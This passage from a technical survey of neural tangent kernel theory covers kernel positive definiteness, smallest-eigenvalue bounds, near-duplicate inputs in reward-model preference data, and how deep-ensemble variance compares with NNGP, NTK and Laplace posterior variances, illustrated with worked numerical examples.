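The NTK is the NNGP kernel plus a term with no negative eigenvalues, so it is enough to prove that the NNGP kernel is positive definite. If that kernel is positive definite at one layer, it is also positive definite at the next, so only the first hidden layer needs checking. On the sphere, the first hidden layer's kernel is a power series in the inner product $x^\top x'$. By a classical theorem, such a kernel is strictly positive definite in every dimension if and only if infinitely many even and infinitely many odd powers have positive coefficients. A non-polynomial activation gives the series infinitely many terms, and the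 bias mixes even and odd powers.

The bias is necessary here. For the ReLU, $\phi(t)-\phi(-t)=t$, so a network with one hidden layer and no biases satisfies

$$f(x)-f(-x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_j a_j\,b_j^\top x,$$

which is linear in $x$. Place six inputs at the corners of a regular hexagon and add up the outputs with alternating signs. The total is zero for every setting of the weights, so the gradients satisfy the same relation and the NTK matrix is singular at any width. *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) gives the general version, in which any collection of more than $d$ opposite pairs on the sphere in $d$ dimensions makes the matrix singular.

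The restriction to the sphere is unnecessary. In *The Positivity of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Carvalho, Costa and colleagues (2024) proved that the kernel is strictly positive definite for any distinct inputs, at any depth, if the network has biases and its activation is continuous, differentiable almost everywhere and not a polynomial. Without biases, the result also requires that no input be a multiple of another.

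Their argument is easiest to follow for a smooth activation and inputs that are single numbers. If the matrix had a zero eigenvalue, there would be nonzero coefficients (after dropping any inputs with coefficient zero) such that

$$\sum_{i=1}^N u_i\,\phi(bx_i+c)=0\quad\text{for all } b \text{ and } c.$$

Differentiate this once with respect to $b$ and once with respect to $c$. Multiplying the second result by $x_N$ and subtracting the first leaves

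$$\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}u_i\,(x_N-x_i)\,\phi'(bx_i+c)=0,$$

which has one input fewer and one derivative more. Because the inputs are distinct, no remaining coefficient is zero. After $N-1$ rounds, a nonzero multiple of the derivative $\phi^{(N-1)}$ vanishes everywhere, so $\phi$ must be a polynomial. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, so for the general case Carvalho and colleagues used finite differences instead of derivatives.

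The assumption fails for polynomial activations. With $\phi(t)=t^2$ and one hidden layer, the output is always a quadratic function of a one-dimensional input, so the kernel matrix for any four inputs is singular.

These proofs cover fully connected networks. Yang's convergence theorem shows that a transformer's kernel has a limit, but not that the limit is positive definite.

### What the assumption is for

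One use of the assumption is to show that training reaches zero loss. Under squared loss, the error along each eigenvector shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue, so the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\lambda_{\min}t}$. If $\Theta$ has a zero eigenvalue, training never changes the outputs along its eigenvector. For example, if the hexagon's corners are labelled alternately $+1$ and $-1$, the infinitely wide ReLU network without biases, started from zero outputs, predicts 0 at every corner throughout training. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a positive-definite kernel's ability to fit any labels normally makes the data separable. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) includes its own proof of positive definiteness for networks with biases.

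The assumption also lets us write $\Theta^{-1}$ in the formulas for the trained network's mean and variance, but this is mostly a convenience. If $\Theta$ is singular, the limit of training still exists, and the formulas use a pseudo-inverse instead. With a ridge penalty, the matrix to invert is $\Theta+\lambda I$, which is positive definite even when $\Theta$ is singular.

The use that matters most for confidence intervals is the existence of good parameters. Let $h$ be the vector of true rewards at the $N$ inputs, let $G$ be the matrix whose columns are the gradients at the starting weights, and suppose the network's outputs start at zero. The linearised network reproduces the true rewards if some weight change $w$ satisfies $G^\top w=h$. When $\Theta=G^\top G$ is positive definite, the smallest solution is

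$$w^*=G\,\Theta^{-1}h,\qquad \|w^*\|^2=h^\top\Theta^{-1}h.$$

The linear theory requires the true reward to be linear in the features, which is normally a substantial claim about the world. Positive definiteness guarantees this on any finite list of inputs, and proofs for neural bandits and the 2024 theorem for reward models rely on this step. The list has to include every input at which someone will use the confidence interval, not only the labelled ones. Positive definiteness ensures that $w^*$ exists, but the linear confidence interval also needs a bound $S$ on its length.

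### Two nearly identical inputs

Consider two inputs with the NTK matrix

$$\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}1&1-\varepsilon\\1-\varepsilon&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of $\Theta$ are $(1,1)$, with eigenvalue $2-\varepsilon$, and $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue $\varepsilon$. If both true rewards are 1, then $h^\top\Theta^{-1}h=2/(2-\varepsilon)$, which is about 1. If they are 1 and $-1$, the value is $2/\varepsilon$, or 200 at $\varepsilon=0.01$. The weights then have to move a distance of about 14.1 instead of about 1.

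The matrix is positive definite in both cases, so every theorem that assumes this applies. But with $\lambda=1$, the bound $S$ enters the multiplier of the confidence interval directly. At an input with kernel value 1 and no data in its direction, the interval extends at least 14.1 on either side of the estimate. The reward is already known to be 1 or $-1$, so the guarantee is valid but useless there.

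To illustrate how close two inputs have to be for this to happen, the table uses two inputs 3° apart and the bias-free ReLU kernels from the earlier recursion, scaled so that the diagonal entries are 1.

| Kernel | $\varepsilon$ | $h^\top\Theta^{-1}h$ for rewards 1 and $-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| NNGP, 1 hidden layer | 0.0014 | 1,480 |
| NTK, 1 hidden layer | 0.0097 | 207 |
| NNGP, 10 hidden layers | 0.0012 | 1,630 |
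| NTK, 10 hidden layers | 0.078 | 26 |

The last two columns of the table use the NNGP matrix in place of the NTK matrix. When the angle between the two inputs is small, $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the square of the angle for the NNGP kernel. For the NTK it is proportional to the angle itself, because the ReLU's slope jumps at zero and a few units switch on between the two inputs. Depth makes the NNGP kernel slightly worse and the NTK much better. According to *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), the off-diagonal entries of the scaled ReLU NTK matrix all approach 1/4 in the limit of infinite depth, taken after infinite width. The value for rewards of 1 and $-1$ would then fall to 2.7. Close inputs are still far from that limit, as the last row of the table shows.

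### Lower bounds on the smallest eigenvalue

Several groups have bounded the smallest eigenvalue for larger datasets. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) surveys this work and notes that the assumptions about initialisation, activation and data differ considerably. The assumptions about data matter most here because they determine whether near-duplicates can occur.

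Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, training only the input weights on data drawn uniformly from a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The model has $md$ parameters, so its kernel matrix has rank at most $md$ and must be singular if there are more examples than that. They proved that once $md$ exceeds the number of examples by only a logarithmic factor, the smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant and the model can fit arbitrary labels. In simulations with $d=20$, the matrix stopped being singular almost exactly when the number of parameters passed the number of examples. The positive constant comes from the high-degree part of the activation. In high dimensions, that part adds almost nothing to the similarity between two different random inputs but does add to each input's similarity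 with itself, so it acts like a built-in ridge penalty.

*Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2021) shows that for deep ReLU networks, the smallest eigenvalue is of order $d$ when the squared length of the inputs is also of order $d$. This makes it a fixed fraction of the kernel's diagonal entries at any fixed depth. The result also holds at finite width if any one layer has roughly as many units as there are examples. The inputs must be independent draws from a distribution under which smooth functions of the input stay close to their average, such as a Gaussian, and the dimension $d$ must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of examples. Once centred, such draws are almost perpendicular, so near-duplicates practically never occur.

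Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, assumed no distribution for the inputs. They required only that the inputs lie on a unit sphere in $d \geq 3$ dimensions and that each is at least $\delta$ away from every other input and from that input's opposite point. For a wide enough ReLU network with one hidden layer, the smallest eigenvalue is then at least of order $d^{-3}\delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors. It is also at most of order $\delta'$, the distance between the two closest inputs. The upper bound is more informative for real datasets, because a single pair of near-duplicates forces a small eigenvalue, however well separated the other inputs are.

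If the dimension stays fixed, even uniformly random data contain closer pairs as the dataset grows. On the ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the bounds of Karhadkar and colleagues put the smallest eigenvalue between about $1/N^2$ and $1/N$, again up to logarithmic factors. The assumption therefore holds by a smaller margin with more data. The restriction to the sphere is less serious than it looks, because one can append a constant coordinate to each input and rescale the result to length 1. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) uses this method to bound the eigenvalue for ReLU networks on separated data that don't lie on a sphere.

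### Checking the assumption before training

In *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs*, Lyu (2026) replaced the assumption with a test. The paper studies physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation at chosen points, so each row of the kernel matrix corresponds to a constraint instead of a labelled example. Lyu proved that the infinite-width matrix is positive definite exactly when the constraints are linearly independent, which can be checked before training by computing the rank of a finite matrix. The result covers networks with one hidden layer, biases and a smooth non-polynomial activation, which excludes the ReLU. The question remains open for deeper networks.

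The experiments show the same effect as the two-input example. Lyu took six pairs of constraints and made the second constraint in each pair more like the first by lowering a mixing parameter from 1 to 0.1, 0.01 and finally 0. All 480 matrices built from two different constraints, including the original unmixed pairs, had full rank, and all 120 with exact duplicates were singular. But the smallest eigenvalue shrank relative to the largest as the constraints became more alike. In the widest networks, with 16,384 units, training on targets that contrasted the two constraints left a larger fraction of the loss each time the mixing parameter was lowered between 1 and 0.01, in all six families.

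A small eigenvalue also raises the width the theory requires. One of the three terms in Lyu's width condition grows as $1/\lambda_0^3$, where $\lambda_0$ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue. Reducing $\lambda_0$ from 1 to 0.01, with everything else fixed, multiplies that term by a million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and much narrower networks behaved well in the experiments.

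### Preference data

Comparisons are also linear observations of a network, since each one concerns the difference between two outputs. Their kernel matrix $H$ can be singular even if the NTK matrix of the responses is positive definite. For example, if a dataset compares A with B, B with C, and A with C, the third reward difference is the sum of the other two, so $H$ is singular. $H$ is positive definite only if the comparisons form no closed loop when drawn as links between responses. Ranking four responses gives six comparisons, of which only three are independent.

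Near-duplicates are a more common problem. The two responses in a comparison share a prompt, which may be much longer than either response, and they may differ in a single decisive word or number. If their scaled kernel value is $1-\varepsilon$, the comparison's diagonal entry in $H$ is $2\varepsilon$. This entry is small because the comparison depends only on the direction $(1,-1)$, which is the kernel's eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. In the single-comparison example in the previous section, the fitted difference reached 2.2 at $Ht=10$. Reaching that point takes 5 units of time when the kernel value is 0, and 500 units when $\varepsilon=0.01$.

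The bound $S$ depends on the true rewards, so disagreement between near-duplicates makes it large only when their true rewards differ. If annotators pick between two paraphrases more or less at random, the true rewards are nearly equal and $h^\top\Theta^{-1}h$ stays small, although a network trained to fit every recorded choice still has to move its weights a long way. If one response contains a correct answer and the other a wrong one, the true rewards differ and the large bound is unavoidable. A thousand such pairs, unrelated to one another, with rewards of 1 and $-1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ in each pair, give $h^\top\Theta^{-1}h=200{,}000$ and $S\approx 447$. If all two thousand responses were unrelated, the values would be 2,000 and about 45.

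However, similar texts don't always have similar gradients. Adding the word "not" may change a pretrained language model's gradient a lot, so $\varepsilon$ has to be measured on the model in question.

### The rank of last-layer features

Many uncertainty methods for reward models use only the last-layer embedding $e(x,y)$, a vector of $k$ numbers. If the rows of a matrix $E$ are the embeddings of $N$ responses, the kernel matrix is $EE^\top$. Its rank is at most $k$, so it is singular whenever $N>k$. With $k=4{,}096$ and $N=10{,}000$, at least 5,904 eigenvalues are exactly zero. Using differences between embeddings doesn't remove this limit on the rank, because the differences also have only $k$ coordinates.

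This doesn't contradict the theorems about the NNGP kernel, which is the infinite-width limit of the last-layer kernel, because in that limit the width exceeds any number of inputs. At finite width, the last-layer kernel can be positive definite only if the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, while the full NTK needs only at least as many parameters as inputs. A language model with billions of parameters easily meets that requirement. Repeated inputs would still make the full NTK matrix singular, but the parameter count doesn't force it to be.

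A ridge penalty makes the last-layer matrix $M=\lambda I+\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ invertible, so a developer can always compute the elliptical uncertainty. But the penalty doesn't guarantee that any last-layer parameters reproduce the true rewards. With 10,000 responses and 4,096 coordinates, a linear head can match the true rewards only if those rewards satisfy at least 5,904 independent linear equations. Positive definiteness of the full NTK doesn't ensure that they do.

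## The spread of predictions across very wide networks, from 2019

Very wide networks trained on the same labels still make different predictions away from the training inputs, because their random starting functions differ. An exact formula for the spread of these predictions has existed since 2019. It resembles the formula for a Bayesian posterior variance, but in general the two differ, and much of the later work deals with that difference.

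### The variance of a trained ensemble

With $q=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}$ for the row of weights on the training labels, the earlier formula for a fully trained network becomes

$$f_\infty(x) = q\,s + \big[f_0(x) - q\,f_0(X)\big].$$

The label term $q\,s$ is the same for every network. The starting outputs in the bracket are jointly Gaussian with the NNGP kernel $K$ as their covariance, so Lee and colleagues obtained a normal distribution with mean $q\,s$ and variance

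$$V_{\text{ens}}(x) = K(x,x) - 2\,q\,K(X,x) + q\,K(X,X)\,q^\top .$$

In this formula, the NNGP kernel describes how random the starting function was, and the NTK, through $q$, describes how training corrects that function. If training stops at time $t$, the same formula holds with $q_t=\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}(I-e^{-\Theta t})$ in place of $q$. Lee and colleagues also found in simulations that the theory accurately described the variation across ensembles of finite networks.

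There are two Bayesian variances to compare this with. Conditioning the random starting network on passing exactly through the labels gives the NNGP posterior, with variance

$$V_{\text{NNGP}}(x) = K(x,x) - K(x,X)\,K^{-1}K(X,x).$$

This is exact Bayesian inference for an infinitely wide network whose prior is the distribution of its random weights. Replacing $K$ by $\Theta$ throughout gives $V_{\text{NTK}}$, the posterior variance of a Gaussian process whose prior covariance is the NTK. This process has posterior mean $q\,s$, the same as the ensemble's mean.

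Suppose there is one training input and one test input. The NNGP kernel is 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, and the NTK is 2 on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. Then $q=0.8/2=0.4$.

| | Calculation | Variance at the test input |
|---|---|---|
| NNGP posterior | $1-0.5^2$ | 0.75 |
| Ensemble, all layers trained | $1-2(0.4)(0.5)+0.4^2$ | 0.76 |
| NTK posterior | $2-0.8^2/2$ | 1.68 |

The ensemble and the NTK posterior make the same average prediction, yet one variance is more than twice the other. The ratio also changes with the distance from the data, as the bias-free ReLU network with one hidden layer shows:

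| Angle between test and training input | NNGP posterior | Ensemble | NTK posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 0.0027 | 0.0028 | 0.039 |
| 60° | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.56 |
| 90° | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.95 |

The NTK posterior's standard deviation is about 1.5 times the ensemble's at 90° and 3.7 times at 3°, so no single multiplier converts one into the other.

### Why training samples from neither posterior

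One can sample from a Gaussian process posterior by drawing a function $f_0$ from the prior and correcting it to pass through the labels $s$, using $f_0(x)+w\,(s-f_0(X))$ for some weights $w$. This works if the remainder $f_0(x)-w\,f_0(X)$ is independent of $f_0(X)$, because fixing the values at the training inputs $X$ then does not affect the remainder. For Gaussian variables, independence means zero covariance, which requires $w=K(x,X)K^{-1}$ when the prior has kernel $K$.

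In the example, the correct weight for the NNGP prior is 0.5, but gradient descent on all layers uses 0.4. The remainder keeps a covariance of $0.5-0.4=0.1$ with the starting output at the training input, so the trained network isn't a sample from the NNGP posterior. A weight of 0.4 is correct for the NTK posterior, but the starting function has variance 1, while the NTK prior has variance 2.

If we train only the last layer, the NTK reduces to the NNGP kernel. The starting function and the correction then use the same kernel, so each trained network is a sample from the NNGP posterior. The two kernels are also proportional in a linear network without biases. Lee and colleagues concluded that, apart from such cases, gradient descent doesn't sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

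### Adding the missing variance

A Bayesian treatment of the linearised network would put a random coefficient on every gradient feature. But in the network's starting function, only the last-layer features have random coefficients, and those from earlier layers have coefficients of zero.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, supplied the missing randomness by hand. They gave each ensemble member a fixed random function

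$$\delta(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top\theta^*,$$

where $\theta^*$ is an independent draw of starting weights with the last layer's weights set to zero. The member predicts $f+\delta$, and training adjusts only $f$. At infinite width, $\delta$ is independent of $f_0$ and has covariance $\Theta-K$, so the sum starts with covariance $\Theta$. The gradients are unchanged, and so is $q$. The starting function now matches the correction, which makes each trained member a sample from the NTK posterior.

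In the two-input example, $\delta$ has variance 1 at each input and covariance 0.3 between them. It adds $1-2(0.4)(0.3)+0.4^2=0.92$ to the ensemble's 0.76, for a total of 1.68. This addition is itself a variance, so it can't be negative. Likewise, the NNGP posterior uses the weights that make the remainder's variance as small as possible, so an ensemble with any other weights must have at least as much. Together these give the ordering that He and colleagues proved:

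$$V_{\text{NTK}} \ge V_{\text{ens}} \ge V_{\text{NNGP}}.$$

With noisy labels, the ordering can fail unless each member's labels get their own added noise. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and each member has a matching penalty on the distance from its starting weights, which lowers the weight on the training label to $0.8/3=0.27$. If all members fit the same noisy label, their variance is 0.80, compared with 0.875 for the NNGP posterior and 1.79 for the NTK posterior. An ordinary ensemble with a penalty and no added noise can therefore be more confident than either posterior. The older method of randomised priors adds fresh noise to each member's labels, which raises the ensemble variance to 0.876 and restores the ordering.

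He and colleagues first tested their correction on 20 points in two clusters, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. Only the corrected ensemble matched the variance of the exact NTK posterior; the others were overconfident away from the data. In a regression on flight delays, the corrected ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones on flights similar to the training data, but their performance fell less on flights from later in the year. On handwritten digits, they made about 0.2% more errors. When the test set also contained images of letters, on which every prediction counted as wrong, their error at a confidence threshold of 0.6 was more than 15% lower than that of any other ensemble. In a larger experiment, with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested also on photographs of house numbers, the corrected ensembles had no clear advantage of this kind.

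When labels are noiseless, doubling the NTK doubles the variance of the NTK posterior but changes neither the mean nor the ensemble variance. The scale is therefore a modelling choice, and a larger variance isn't necessarily better. He et al. tuned the scale for classification and found that it could trade performance on familiar inputs against performance on unfamiliar ones.

### What finite width adds

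In a finite network the kernel is random too, so ensemble members differ in how they correct their starting functions as well as in the functions themselves. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, separated these effects for linearised networks of width $m$:

$$V \approx V^a + V^c + V^i + V^{\text{cor}} + O(1/m^2).$$

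The term $V^a$ treats the kernel as fixed at its average and approaches the formula of Lee and colleagues as the width grows. The term $V^c$ is approximately the variance of $\Theta_0(x,X)\,\Theta_0(X,X)^{-1}s$, the label term that all networks share in the limit. $V^i$ comes from the random kernel acting on the random starting outputs, and $V^{\text{cor}}$ comes from correlations between the two sources of noise. The last three terms shrink in proportion to $1/m$.

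Unlike $V^a$, the term $V^c$ depends on the labels, and doubling every label quadruples it. If we subtract each member's starting output so that every member begins at zero, only $V^c$ remains. At infinite width, such an ensemble has no spread, however little data it was trained on. So an ensemble's spread can depend heavily on a detail of initialisation that has no effect on its average prediction.

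The decomposition is an approximation. The variance at finite width is strictly undefined because rare starting weights make the kernel matrix nearly singular, and Kobayashi and colleagues used an expansion that ignores these cases. Their proof covers one hidden layer and assumes that the kernel's randomness is uncorrelated with the starting outputs. The argument for deeper networks is only informal, but ensembles of 100 deeper linearised networks showed the predicted scaling on subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. When networks with one hidden layer train without linearisation, and the kernel moves by order $1/m$ during training, the variance differs from the linearised value by at most the same order as the $1/m$ corrections. This difference can hide smaller effects that the linearised theory predicts.

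### Linearised Laplace, the finite-network version

The same posterior can be computed around a single trained network. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained weights, $\varphi(x)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\hat\theta)$ the gradient at those weights, and $\Phi$ the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the training inputs. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over the weights with a Gaussian centred on $\hat\theta$, whose inverse covariance is the curvature of the penalised loss. Linearised Laplace leaves out the network's own second derivatives and also makes predictions with the linearised network. With a standard normal prior and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, its variance is

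$$V_{\text{Lap}}(x)=\varphi(x)^\top\Big(I+\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi^\top\Phi\Big)^{-1}\varphi(x)=\hat\Theta(x,x)-\hat\Theta(x,X)\big(\hat\Theta(X,X)+\sigma^2I\big)^{-1}\hat\Theta(X,x),$$

where $\hat\Theta$ is the empirical NTK at the trained weights.

The right-hand side is the NTK posterior with a finite network's kernel. The middle expression is $\sigma^2$ times the squared elliptical uncertainty, with $z=\varphi(x)$ and $\lambda=\sigma^2$. So an NTK posterior, linearised Laplace and an elliptical formula with full-gradient features are the same calculation. But the features depend on the labels through $\hat\theta$, which violates a condition of the linear confidence bound.

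The Bayesian justification also has a gap. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) points out that the classical argument for the Laplace approximation lets the data grow while the number of parameters stays fixed, whereas modern networks often have more parameters than examples. Linearised Laplace still usually performs better than the version that uses the nonlinear network for prediction.

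The calculation requires a very large matrix: either the kernel matrix, which has 10 billion entries for 100,000 training examples, or a matrix with one row and column for every parameter. Wilson and colleagues avoid both by sampling. For each ensemble member, they linearise the network at $\hat\theta$, add Gaussian noise to all the weights, and train the linear model on the original data. Because the noise affects every layer, the random starting function has the same kernel, up to scale, as the training that corrects it, whereas in an ordinary ensemble the two kernels differ.

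Under squared loss with no label noise, each sample keeps the part of its random perturbation that is perpendicular to all the training gradients. If the perturbation has unit variance in every direction, the variance at $x$ is the squared length of the part of $\varphi(x)$ perpendicular to those gradients. In the two-input example, the test gradient has squared length 2, of which $0.8^2/2=0.32$ lies along the training gradient, leaving 1.68 again. Training the linear models took about a tenth as long as training a full ensemble, because they start close to a solution. In *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek (2024) extended the infinite-width theory to noisy labels and derived an estimator for the posterior covariance.

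### What a last-layer posterior leaves out

A Bayesian last layer takes less computation. It applies Bayesian linear regression to the activations of the final hidden layer and treats all earlier weights as known. Its features form one block of the full gradient. If $\varphi_r(x)$ contains the $r$ last-layer features and $\varphi_m(x)$ the gradients for the $m$ earlier weights (here $m$ counts weights, not units), the full kernel is the sum of the two blocks' kernels. Adding a kernel to the prior never lowers the posterior variance, by the same argument that gave the ordering above. A last-layer posterior therefore never has more variance than linearised Laplace on the full network with the same noise level.

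Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, restore part of the missing variance without working in the full gradient space. They approximate the earlier gradients as a linear function of the last-layer features, $\varphi_m(x)\approx A\,\varphi_r(x)$, and choose $A$ by least squares on the training data:

$$A=\Phi_m^\top\Phi_r\,(\Phi_r^\top\Phi_r)^{-1}.$$

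The full gradient is then approximately $B\varphi_r(x)$, where $B$ stacks $A$ on top of the identity matrix, so $B^\top B=I+A^\top A$. Substituting this into the posterior gives

$$V_{\text{rich}}(x)=\varphi_r(x)^\top\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\Phi_r^\top\Phi_r+(I+A^\top A)^{-1}\Big)^{-1}\varphi_r(x).$$

An ordinary Bayesian last layer has $I$ in place of $(I+A^\top A)^{-1}$, so the correction widens the prior on the last-layer weights, giving it covariance $I+A^\top A$. The paper's main theorem is that the corrected variance is never smaller than the ordinary one, which follows because $(I+A^\top A)^{-1}$ is never larger than $I$.

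Suppose that $\sigma^2=1$, that 99 training examples have last-layer features $(1,0)$ and one has $(0,1)$, and that $A^\top A=3I$. The correction then raises the variance from 0.0100 to 0.0101 at $(1,0)$ and from 0.5 to 0.8 at $(0,1)$. It matters most in directions with few training examples, but its size is also hardest to estimate there. Without the one example at $(0,1)$, $\Phi_r^\top\Phi_r$ would have no inverse and the data wouldn't determine $A$ in that direction at all.

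The projection also discards whatever part of the earlier gradients the last-layer features can't predict, so two responses with the same last-layer embedding receive the same uncertainty even if their full gradients differ. The theorem compares the corrected variance only with the ordinary last-layer variance, so it doesn't guarantee that the corrected variance is close to that of the full NTK posterior.

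For $N$ examples and $p$ parameters, the cost of inference falls from order $N^3+N^2p$ for the full posterior to $r^3+Nr^2$, the same as for an ordinary Bayesian last layer. A random subset of $k$ examples reduces it further. The paper bounds the resulting error in the variance by a term proportional to $1/\sqrt k$ that doesn't grow with $N$, but only if $k$ is at least

$$\frac{8}{3}\log\frac{4r}{\delta}\left(\frac{8C^2}{\lambda_{\min}}\right)^2.$$

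Here $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, $C$ bounds the length of the transformed feature vectors, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of their average outer product. With $r$ features, that eigenvalue can't exceed $C^2/r$, so the threshold grows at least as fast as $r^2$. For 100 features and $\delta=0.05$, the threshold is already about 15 million examples, so the evidence for subsampling at ordinary dataset sizes is experimental.

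For regression, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues used five small tabular datasets from the UCI repository and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They measured the negative log-likelihood of the test labels, where lower is better. It penalises both wrong predictions and variances that are too large or too small.

| Dataset | Ordinary last layer | Corrected | Corrected, 40% of the data | Deep ensemble |
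|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 2.78 | 2.61 | 2.62 | 2.48 |
| Concrete | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.15 |
| Energy | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Power | 2.82 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.75 |
| Wine Quality | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

The correction outperforms the ordinary last layer on all five datasets. On Concrete, the gain of 0.29 means the corrected model assigns a typical test label about 1.3 times the probability density that the ordinary last layer does. A deep ensemble still does better on three of them.

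The other experiments test whether the uncertainty is useful for making decisions and recognising unfamiliar inputs. In the Wheel Bandit, an algorithm must explore to find an action that gives a high reward only in a small region. Regret is the reward it misses, relative to a random policy. AUROC is the probability that an unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, and guessing gives 0.5. The corrected CIFAR-10 results use subsampling.

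| Test | Ordinary last layer | Corrected | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel Bandit regret, easiest version | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.46 (variational last layer) |
| Wheel Bandit regret, hardest version | 55.8 | 21.8 | 24.4 (variational last layer) |
| AUROC, white wine after training on red | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 (variational last layer) |
| CIFAR-10 negative log-likelihood | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.31 (dropout) |
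| CIFAR-10 calibration error | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.013 (dropout) |
| AUROC, house numbers after CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 (dropout) |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 after CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 (deep ensemble) |

A variational last layer learns a distribution over the last-layer weights during training, and dropout switches off random units at prediction time. The wine result is the most informative about the correction itself, because multiplying every variance by the same constant would leave the AUROC unchanged. The rise from 0.88 to 0.96 must therefore come from a change in which inputs look uncertain. The gains in likelihood and regret could come partly from larger variances overall. On the image tasks, AUROC improves by about as much as the standard errors.

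### Estimates from a single network

Several methods obtain the variance by solving a regression problem, without an ensemble or a large matrix inverse. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) starts a wide network at zero output and trains it to predict each training input's NTK similarity to the test input. The network's prediction at the test input is $\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}\Theta(X,x)$, and subtracting it from $\Theta(x,x)$ gives the variance. In the two-input example, the training label is 0.8, the prediction is $0.4\times0.8=0.32$, and the variance is $2-0.32=1.68$.

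This is the NTK posterior variance, although Zanger and colleagues call it the variance of a deep ensemble. An ensemble would have this variance only with He and colleagues' correction, and an ordinary ensemble gives 0.76. To avoid training a new network for every test input, Zanger and colleagues train one network that takes the test input as a second argument. The method is therefore approximate, because the network has to generalise to test inputs that were not in its training data.

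Random network distillation trains one network to imitate another, fixed random network on the training inputs, and uses the squared error at a new input as the uncertainty. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that at infinite width this error corresponds to the variance of a deep ensemble. If the imitator starts at zero, the formula for the trained network gives its error at $x$ as the random target's value minus $q$ times the target's values at the training inputs, which is the same bracket as in the ensemble formula. The expected squared error in the example is 0.76. With a target whose covariance is the NTK, it becomes 1.68, in line with the paper's construction for Bayesian inference. For a Gaussian error, a single squared error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$ times the variance it estimates, so a user has to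 average over several targets.

Starting a network with covariance $\Theta$ makes its trained predictions match those of a conditioned Gaussian process in regression, but not in semi-gradient temporal-difference learning. In temporal-difference learning, a network estimates the value of a state $x_i$, which is the total future reward to expect from it. The target is $\rho_i+\gamma f(x_i')$, where $\rho_i$ is the reward just received, $x_i'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The semi-gradient version treats this target as a constant when it computes the gradient. Its errors depend on the differences $f(x_i)-\gamma f(x_i')$, but each error changes the prediction at $x$ in proportion to $\Theta(x,x_i)$ alone. Conditioning a Gaussian process on the same differences would use $\Theta(x,x_i)-\gamma\,\Theta(x,x_i')$.

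*An NTK Theory Approach to UCB Estimation in Semi-gradient TD Learning* (Wu, van der Vaart and colleagues, 2026) shows that the network's variance can't be reconciled with the posterior variance in semi-gradient TD learning. The paper instead derives an upper confidence bound on the value function directly and shows that a neural network can estimate it. Reward models train on a fixed set of comparisons, so this result doesn't apply to them.

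### Variances that ignore the labels

Once the kernel and noise level are fixed, the infinite-width ensemble variance and both posterior variances depend only on the training inputs, not the labels, just like the elliptical uncertainty. The same is true of linearised Laplace under squared loss once its gradient features are fixed.

A developer can compute how much a new example would reduce the variance before paying anyone to label it. *AdaptNTK* (2026) uses the posterior variance from a trained network's empirical NTK in this way to choose new training data for neural networks that model interactions between atoms.

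The variances measure a lack of nearby data and don't depend on the scores, which limits what they can detect. Two datasets with the same responses give identical variances, even if the scores are consistent in one and random in the other. Nor can the variances be used to detect systematic error. If annotators consistently favour long answers regardless of their content, more data on long answers shrinks the variance just as it would if the annotators were right.

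In practice, the labels can affect the uncertainty estimate through the noise level or the kernel. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) compares two estimators based on the gradients of a trained network. The first assumes the same noise level everywhere and uses the labels directly only to estimate that level, so its estimate is high mainly for inputs far from the training data. The second weights each training example by its squared leave-one-out error, the error the linearised model would make on that example if trained without it. Its estimate is higher around examples whose labels the model predicts badly.

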